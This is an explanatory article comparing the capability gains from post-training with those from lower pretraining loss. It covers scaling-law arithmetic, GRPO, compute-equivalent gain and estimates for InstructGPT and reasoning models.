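# How much post-training adds to AI capability compared with lower pretraining loss

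## What are pretraining loss, post-training and effective compute?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Post-training is all the training after that, which teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and use software tools. A model that has been pretrained but not post-trained is called a base model.

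Pretraining and post-training both make models more useful, and developers have to divide money, computers and staff between them. Their contributions are hard to compare because researchers measure pretraining with a single number, the loss, and post-training with many separate benchmark scores in mathematics, programming and other domains. Researchers also have formulas that link the loss to the amount of computation spent. To compare the two phases, they usually convert both contributions into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

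### Next-token loss

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text that was not in the model's training data. A model with a loss of 1.94 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

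Anyone who has the model can measure its loss, but outsiders usually cannot. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares losses only among DeepSeek's own base models, because the interfaces companies sell access through do not allow the test.

The best-known account of how loss falls comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

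L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As a rule of thumb, training compute is C ≈ 6ND, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

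To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^23 operations, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The larger model would have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss would be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or 1.86. That is 0.07 nats lower, a fall of less than 4 per cent. However, most of the loss is the 1.69 that training cannot remove. The part that training can remove falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or by about 29 per cent. The formula does not predict how much that reduction would help a model solve a mathematics problem or repair a program.

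The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them from 240 data points recovered from a chart in the original paper. The published constants fitted those points badly, partly because they were rounded and partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. They also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had 20. The new constants imply a ratio of about 20, and with them the same tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.05 nats.

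| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

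The formula is also less reliable far outside the range of the original runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its errors grew with the gap in compute between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. And the ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more tokens than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. These developers accept a somewhat higher loss in exchange for lower running costs.

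### The stages of post-training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it documents every stage in the making of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion parameters. Its pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, and then another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is still the base model. But the midtraining data deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so the two phases are not entirely separate.

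Post-training proper began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still predicts the next token, but the text consists of good responses to requests, including long passages of step-by-step reasoning. Preference tuning came next. It uses pairs of responses and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

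An older form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. People compare several responses from the fine-tuned model, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer. RL then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimisation, which takes less compute because it learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

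These stages use far less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the smaller Olmo 3 models, reports about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts, compared with 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. The prompt count understates the amount of training, since the model writes several long attempts at each prompt. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training. The team later ran RL for 21 more days on fewer chips to produce an improved version.

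Other developers vary the order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that people training models for reasoning and for work with software tools often skip preference tuning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then merged more than ten of them into one model through distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities its teachers assign to each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, treats post-training as a repeating cycle of fine-tuning, RL and evaluation, in whatever order a release needs.

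### One step of reinforcement learning

Much of the recent growth in post-training has come from RL with verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can assign. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name, replacing the reward model in RLHF with a verification function. The function may compare an answer with a known correct one in mathematics, or run a suite of tests in programming, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes. An agent, which is a model that acts through software over many steps, also needs an environment to act in, so *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system.

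The most widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which, at each training step, the model writes a group of separate attempts at a problem, say eight. A program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of the eight are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single step, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference model.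 Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if it had no effect on the outcome.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode of the method. The same happens when all eight succeed. RL therefore depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

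Researchers measure that ability with pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@k, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a pass@1 of 0.25 has a pass@8 of 0.90, so a group of eight attempts will usually contain a correct one to reinforce. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, pass@8 is 0.008, and more than 99% of groups contain no correct attempt.

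### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

There is no obvious way to compare a rise in accuracy on a programming test with a fall in loss measured in nats per token. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If an improvement raises the score of a model trained with C operations, its CEG is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the higher score.

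Suppose C is 10^24 operations and a post-training technique raises a test score from 40 to 55 per cent. If reaching 55 per cent without the technique would have taken 5 × 10^24 operations, the CEG is 5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as this kind of efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute actually spent, so the improved model's effective compute is 5 × 10^24 operations. If the developer also doubles the real compute, and the gain holds at the larger scale, effective compute reaches 10^25, one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) above the starting point.

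Software progress is the yearly factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If the factor is 4, a capability that needs 16 × 10^24 operations today will need 10^24 in two years.

These conversions are rough. Davidson and colleagues warn that an improvement with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is not as useful overall as five times the pretraining compute, because extra pretraining helps with almost everything, while many post-training techniques help in one area. They also count costs separately, including any increase in inference compute, the computation used each time someone runs the model. A technique that makes a model write ten times as much before answering can have a high CEG and still be expensive.

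*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the CEG as a function of compute, because some improvements cut compute by a larger factor in bigger training runs. A figure from a small experiment may therefore not apply to a large model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, can make the small model look extremely efficient. But Epoch AI points out that the saving depends on the large model already existing, and that distillation does not by itself produce higher capabilities than the large model has.

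The choice of performance measure probably matters more than any of this. A technique that improves a model's programming without changing its next-token loss has a CEG of 1 if performance means loss, but might have a CEG of 5 or 50 if performance means programming.

### Four quantities called a multiplier

People who say that post-training "multiplies" AI progress may mean any of four quantities, which is partly why their estimates differ.

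The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a single improvement is a one-time multiplier, not an annual rate. Suppose a technique has a CEG of 10 and the field finds one like it every three years. Such techniques then contribute a factor of about 2.2 a year to software progress, since 2.2 cubed is roughly 10. Quoting the 10 as an annual rate would greatly exaggerate progress.

Forecasters more often want to compare the yearly rate of all software progress with the rate for loss alone. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that the overall rate is a factor of about 4.5 a year, compared with a loss-based estimate of 3. The ratio between them is 1.5, which compounds to 3.4 over three years. This ratio doesn't measure post-training alone, because better pretraining data can improve performance on tasks by more than the drop in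 loss would suggest.

A developer allocating new chips needs to know how much capability ten times more RL compute would add, compared with ten times more pretraining compute. This comparison holds the algorithms fixed and changes only the amount of compute. In May 2025, Redwood Research judged that the returns to scaling up RL looked better than the returns to scaling up pretraining. Such comparisons depend heavily on how much compute each stage already uses. If RL accounts for 1 per cent of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9 per cent, while multiplying pretraining by ten raises the total almost tenfold. RL can easily add more capability per unit of extra compute at that point, but lose this advantage once its share has grown. Olmo 3's extra 21 days of RL on 224 chips took about 12 per cent as many chip-days as its initial pretraining.

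The remaining quantity is how much the returns to RL rise with better pretraining. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and became important only at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that post-training techniques often start to work only when models are large enough. GRPO illustrates one way this could happen. If better pretraining raises a model's success rate on a hard problem from one in a thousand to one in ten, the share of eight-attempt groups with at least one success rises from 0.8 per cent to 57 per cent, so RL gets a learning signal far more often. Where this effect is strong, the gains from pretraining and RL multiply, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. A fall in loss that barely improves a base model's scores might then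 greatly increase the gains from later RL.

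## How can a model become more capable without a lower pretraining loss?

Post-training can raise a model's scores while its pretraining loss stays the same or gets worse. Loss measures how well a model predicts text that people have written, but users care whether it finishes the tasks they give it. Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between improvement at predicting text and improvement at finishing tasks.

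### A few tokens decide the outcome

Pretraining loss gives every token the same weight. But in a solution to a maths problem, most tokens are connecting words, repeated symbols and layout. Only a few determine whether the answer is right, such as those that set the method or the sign of a term.

Suppose that one token in a thousand is decisive in this sense, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 1.0 to 0.3 nats. Its typical probability of choosing the right token then doubles, from 37 to 74 per cent. The average loss over all tokens falls by 0.001 × 0.7, or 0.0007 nats. Under the original Chinchilla formula, ten times more compute lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by about 0.07 nats, a hundred times as much. A large gain in skill could therefore change the average loss too little to show up in a rounded figure.

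RL seems to concentrate its changes on a small share of tokens. *What Broke & Why* compared the probabilities a model assigned to the same mathematical text before and after RL, and found that the 5 per cent of tokens that changed most accounted for half of the total change. Almost all of the change was on tokens where the model had been unsure what to write. The comparison covered only mathematics, and it doesn't show that the changed tokens caused the higher scores.

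Swapping tokens between models is a better test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model solved 10.0 per cent of 120 competition problems in one attempt, and its RL-trained version solved 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This mixture solved 18.4 per cent, although only about 4 per cent of its tokens came from the RL model. The base model continued from each of these tokens, so an early one could change the rest of the solution.

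*Sparse but Critical* (2026) ran the swap in both directions on a 32-billion-parameter model. Inserting a few of the RL model's tokens into the base model's solutions raised accuracy to the RL model's level, and inserting a few base-model tokens into the RL model's solutions lowered it to the base model's level or below. *TIDE* (2026) reports that disturbing the 5 per cent of tokens it rated most pivotal lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5 per cent.

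The 4 per cent is a share of the tokens in maths solutions only. If such solutions made up 2 per cent of the text used to measure loss, those tokens would be 0.08 per cent of the total, or slightly less than one in a thousand.

Loss can still be very informative when it is measured on the right tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who classed 9 per cent of tokens as key. Models' loss on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with their task performance, while loss on the other 91 per cent had almost no relation to it. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) put this idea into practice. They measured a small model's loss on reasoning written by a much stronger model, and gave more weight to tokens that the stronger model was confident about. They then used small models' weighted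 loss to compare 25 pretraining datasets, and correctly predicted which dataset would be better for a larger model in 81 per cent of pairs. The best alternative measure needed at least 100 times more compute to match that accuracy.

### Imitating writers and selecting what works

Pretraining rewards a model for matching everyone who wrote its training text, including the people who were wrong. Suppose that at some step in a problem, 30 per cent of writers choose a method that works and 70 per cent choose one that fails. A model with the lowest possible loss at that step would give the working method a probability of 0.3, so it would fail 70 per cent of the time when sampled.

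RL scores the model's own attempts, so it can raise the probability of the working method, and with it the success rate at this step, from 30 to, say, 95 per cent. In this example, better performance requires a higher loss, because the model becomes a worse predictor of what people write. Its loss on the original text rises from 0.61 to 2.11 nats.

Small-scale experiments show this kind of selection, though it doesn't always pick the best option. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models of 150 million parameters on a mixture of maths datasets whose solutions had different formats. During RL, the models began writing almost entirely in one format, usually the one that had been most accurate after pretraining. But when the researchers doubled the amount of one dataset, the model settled on that dataset's format and became less accurate.

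Selection also needs something to select from. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theory of why average loss can be a poor guide to this. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scorer keeps the best. For a data distribution π and a model π̂, they define coverage as

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Coverage is the probability that an answer y to a prompt x, drawn from the data, is at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. Lower values are better. Loss depends on the average logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability in the data to its probability under the model, whereas coverage depends on how often that ratio is extremely large.

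Two models with the same loss can differ in which good answers they are likely to produce. If ten good answers are equally common in the data, model A might give each of them half its probability in the data, while model B matches the data on nine but gives the tenth only a thousandth of its probability. The average log ratio of the data's probability to the model's is 0.69 for both, so their losses are equal. In 100 attempts, model A has a fair chance of producing any of the ten, but model B will probably miss the tenth. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the average fit kept improving but coverage of good answers sometimes got worse. They proved their main results for best-of-N sampling, and the link to RL rests partly on earlier experiments.

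### Small gains compound over long tasks

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. A model finishes the task half the time when n is ln 0.5 / ln p. Raising p from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles that number of steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
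| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

If each step depended on a single token, raising the probability of the correct token from 99 to 99.5 per cent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.005 nats. Averaged over a whole body of text, the change would be far too small to notice.

This calculation assumes that steps are independent, meaning that the chance of failing at one step doesn't depend on the task or on what happened earlier. In practice, some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the success rate per step is 99.9 per cent in half of all tasks and 98.1 per cent in the other half. The average is still 99 per cent, but the task length that the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to about 115, because the model keeps succeeding at easy tasks long after it has failed most of the hard ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors in language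 models are correlated and that only a small share of tokens matters, so reliability should fall more slowly with length than a token-by-token calculation suggests. However, if errors are independent, having fewer tokens that matter slows the decline but leaves it exponential. If 9 per cent of tokens matter, a 1,000-token answer still has 90 chances to fail.

The assumption that every error is fatal matters even more. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, a model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step but notices and repairs half of its errors can complete as many steps as one that is 99.5 per cent reliable and repairs none. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes 693 steps half the time, ten times as many as it would without repairs, even though it makes errors just as often. Teaching a model to check its work can therefore help as much as a large improvement in accuracy.

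Some errors are hard to recover from. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) sampled many continuations from each point in failed maths solutions. It found single tokens from which none of the continuations reached the right answer, and from every later point fewer than 5 per cent did. Many of these tokens differed from the ones human annotators had marked as mistakes. An agent can also take actions it cannot undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.

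### Longer reasoning, tools and retries

Researchers measure loss by having the model predict each token from the real text before it. During a task, the model instead continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among the reasons why problem-solving performance is hard to forecast.

RL trains the model on its own attempts, so it can reinforce habits that rarely appear in ordinary text. Published solutions usually leave out false starts, but RL reinforces trying a second method when that leads to more correct answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL model's averaged 6,504. The mixture of the two, which took only a few tokens from the RL model, averaged 6,217, so those few tokens were enough to produce most of the extra length. The longer responses account for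 some of the gain from RL.

Tools and retries work similarly. The model in the earlier example, with a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90, can turn most of its first failures into successes if it can run reliable tests and try again. It needs to learn to run the tests, read the result and start again, but it doesn't need to get better at predicting web pages.

### Diminishing returns to lower loss

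In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats, the first three increases lower it by 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. A thousand times more compute would therefore bring the loss to about 1.78, and the lowest loss the formula allows is 1.69.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested the effect of repeating or paraphrasing existing text. The benefit levelled off as they added more copies, and did so sooner for larger models.

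Part of the floor has little to do with ability. It comes from unpredictable names and phrasing, and from writers disagreeing about the method, which accounted for the 0.61 nats in the example above. RL can reduce this variety in the model's own answers, so the floor on loss does not limit task success.

However, smaller reductions in loss don't necessarily mean smaller gains in capability. Qi and colleagues trained over 100 models through every stage from pretraining to RL. Doubling the pretraining text from 80 to 160 billion tokens left their 1-billion-parameter model's final maths accuracy at about 18 per cent, but raised the 4-billion-parameter model's from 15.7 to 27.8 per cent. This suggests that the smaller model failed to improve at least partly because of its size.

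### Which improvements show up in the loss?

In the 2025 analysis from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt sorted the sources of algorithmic progress by whether they help predict the next token. He noted that almost any improvement could in principle raise task performance without lowering loss, so the right-hand column lists those he expected to do so most.

| Improvements that lower loss | Improvements that can help tasks more than loss |
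|---|---|
| Model architecture | Pretraining data mix |
| Hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) | Better pretraining objectives, such as predicting several tokens at once |
| Amount of data relative to parameters | Longer context, meaning more text that the model can use at once |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | RL algorithms, efficiency and choice of environments |
| More efficient training code | Faster inference code, which buys more reasoning for the same cost |
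| Pretraining data mix | Scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and organises its work) |

The pretraining data mix is in both columns because better data can help both ways. Greenblatt thought scaffolding had so far added very little to general autonomous software engineering. The list is one researcher's judgement from May 2025 and doesn't include a measured contribution for each item.

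### How well does loss predict performance?

The best evidence that loss matters comes from models trained on the same data. In an influential older study, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. It was weaker, at −0.87, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, partly because scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Near such a threshold, a small fall in loss can raise scores noticeably.

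*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Architecture, model size and training settings barely changed the relation between pretraining loss and loss on benchmark answers, but changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially. Qin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text fell on a single curve linking loss to benchmark performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this link the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of loss) and relies on it to draw conclusions from small models.

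These newer tests don't always measure accuracy directly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the model's loss on the correct answer instead. Qin and colleagues did the same for maths and programming because their models, with at most 600 million parameters, were too weak to solve the problems. The results for those two subjects therefore show that one kind of loss predicts another.

Other studies found models with the same loss but different abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss, especially when the loss was close to its minimum. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Adding experts kept lowering the loss and improving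 scores on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. But performance on GSM8K improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling, and RL did not fix this.

This result is compatible with the finding that architecture hardly matters, because the two teams tested different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used knowledge and commonsense benchmarks, where Nakamura and colleagues also found that loss was a good guide. Nakamura's team found the exception in mathematics, when they changed the number of experts.

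The link between pretraining loss and later performance is also weak when developers choose between models of the same size. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. In more than 60 per cent of pairs, the model with the lower next-token loss did worse after fine-tuning, so choosing by loss was worse than choosing at random. This result probably exaggerates the failure, because some versions had trained on filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next token, and next-token loss is an unfair test of such models. Giving the base models a few worked examples and scoring their answers picked the better model in about 70 to 77 per cent of pairs.

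In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of conflict by changing only weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero. In four of their five groups of models, the best results after fine-tuning came from using more weight decay than the amount that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the fifth group, which had the largest models at 4 billion parameters, the same amount was best for both. These results don't show whether the conflict persists in models hundreds of times larger.

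*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmarks and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. It also showed that measuring loss on a different text could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better. A benchmark can depend on loss and still follow a curve that is hard to extrapolate, so the 39 per cent is not the share of cases in which loss identifies the better model.

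Loss is therefore a good guide for comparing base models of similar design that trained on the same data with very different amounts of compute. It also has some value for predicting results after RL, since experiments with chess-playing models link lower pretraining loss to better results at that stage. It is a poor guide for comparing datasets, training objectives or closely matched models, and a worse one for comparing models after post-training. For post-trained models, Qi and colleagues got more useful predictions from a separate reward model that graded the answers, with correlations of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most of their benchmarks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests deciding whether a base model is ready for RL by measuring its pass@k on the target problems, since base models with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher one after RL.

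## How much pretraining compute is a single post-training improvement worth?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that enhancements applied after pretraining typically have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. But a single technique can have a CEG in the thousands on one test and no effect on another. Some of this variation is real, and some comes from how researchers calculate CEG.

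### Turning a score into a compute multiplier

To calculate a CEG, researchers plot benchmark scores against training compute for models that lack the improvement, and draw a curve through the points. They find the compute at which the curve reaches the improved model's score, then divide it by the compute that went into the improved model.

Davidson and colleagues worked through an example using verifiers, which are models that judge candidate solutions to maths problems. The older way to train a verifier was to tell it whether each solution's final answer was right. A newer way gave it human judgements of every step, which raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points. With the older method, a model with roughly 200 times more pretraining compute solved 72 per cent of the problems and the smaller model solved 52 per cent, so the extra compute was worth 20 points. If scores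 rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The CEG is very sensitive to the slope of the line, because halving the slope squares the CEG. If 200 times more compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have a CEG of 200^(8/10), or about 69.

When there are too few models to fit a curve, a direct comparison can give a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). In an earlier experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier picked one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier, which had used about 26 times as much training compute. The CEG was therefore above about 26. This bound requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but the true value could be 30 or 300.

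### InstructGPT and human preferences

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then applying RLHF, using about 13,000 prompts for the fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

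All the GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The CEG on this measure was therefore above 130. The extra training took little compute. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). Fine-tuning it took 4.9, or 0.1 per cent as much, and training the RLHF version took 60, or 1.6 per cent.

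Davidson and colleagues arrived at an even larger number, 3,900. They judged that fine-tuning was worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size and that RLHF added more than another 130-fold increase, and they multiplied the two. They called this measure overly optimistic because it was based on human preference, which the RL had trained the models to satisfy.

Contractors who had provided none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But much of the gain probably came from the model identifying what people were asking for. When a prompt asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT started the story. The largest InstructGPT won 85 per cent of comparisons with plain GPT-3, but only 71 per cent when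 GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples.

InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on many standard language benchmarks, so its CEG on them was 1 or less. It was worse on some, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining text into the RL made these declines smaller without making people like the answers less. Ouyang and colleagues argued that the benchmarks were a poor match for what customers wanted, because classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The factor of 130 is therefore a reasonable measure of how much more helpful people found the model, but not of how much more it knew.

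### Gains and costs of other techniques

Davidson and colleagues used results from other researchers' papers to collect compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) for techniques in five classes. Most of the CEGs were above 5 and many were above 20. The survey covers more than post-training, because it includes prompting and scaffolding, which need no further training.

| Class | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
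|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 for facts, maths and dates; no clear gain in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on two sets of school maths problems | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which has a model explore and test many possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times higher |
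| Choosing solutions | A verifier that picks from 100 attempts | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier tests; at least 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |

Several choices push these figures up. When a benchmark allowed several comparisons between models, the survey usually kept the one with the highest CEG. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to test it where it works well, and are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes the technique look good. But the figures marked "over" are lower bounds.

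The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on the choice of models. The figure of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had trained on too little text for its size. Extra compute had therefore helped less than it should have, which made the prompt look more valuable. Davidson's team repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic and got CEGs between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. Part of the drop may be because the newer tests involved less mathematics.

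The one-time compute needed for an improvement was typically below 1 per cent of training compute, although Minerva was an exception. This figure excludes human labour, which can be substantial. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human labels, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

Post-training compute has also risen since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until around September 2024, when new methods made it possible to scale up post-training effectively. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the RL for DeepSeek-R1, an early open model trained to reason at length, took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. A technique with a CEG of 10 would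 still save a lot of compute at that level, because the developer would use 1.2 times the original compute instead of 10 times, or about 8 times less.

### Reasoning models and the Transformer

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute this improvement was worth. They fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model they thought o1 was probably based on.

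At its highest reasoning setting, o1 had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Estimates across other models and two sets of competition maths problems ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, which made it possible to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would be a factor of roughly 3 from each. The longer reasoning also makes every answer more expensive.

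Epoch AI acknowledges that these numbers are rough. Pairing the models involved guesswork, including the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The fit used few models, and some may have seen test questions during training. The estimate for o1 could also be too low, because OpenAI improved its pretraining methods from one GPT model to the next. The fitted curve attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, which overstates the effect of extra compute and understates how much compute the reasoning training was worth.

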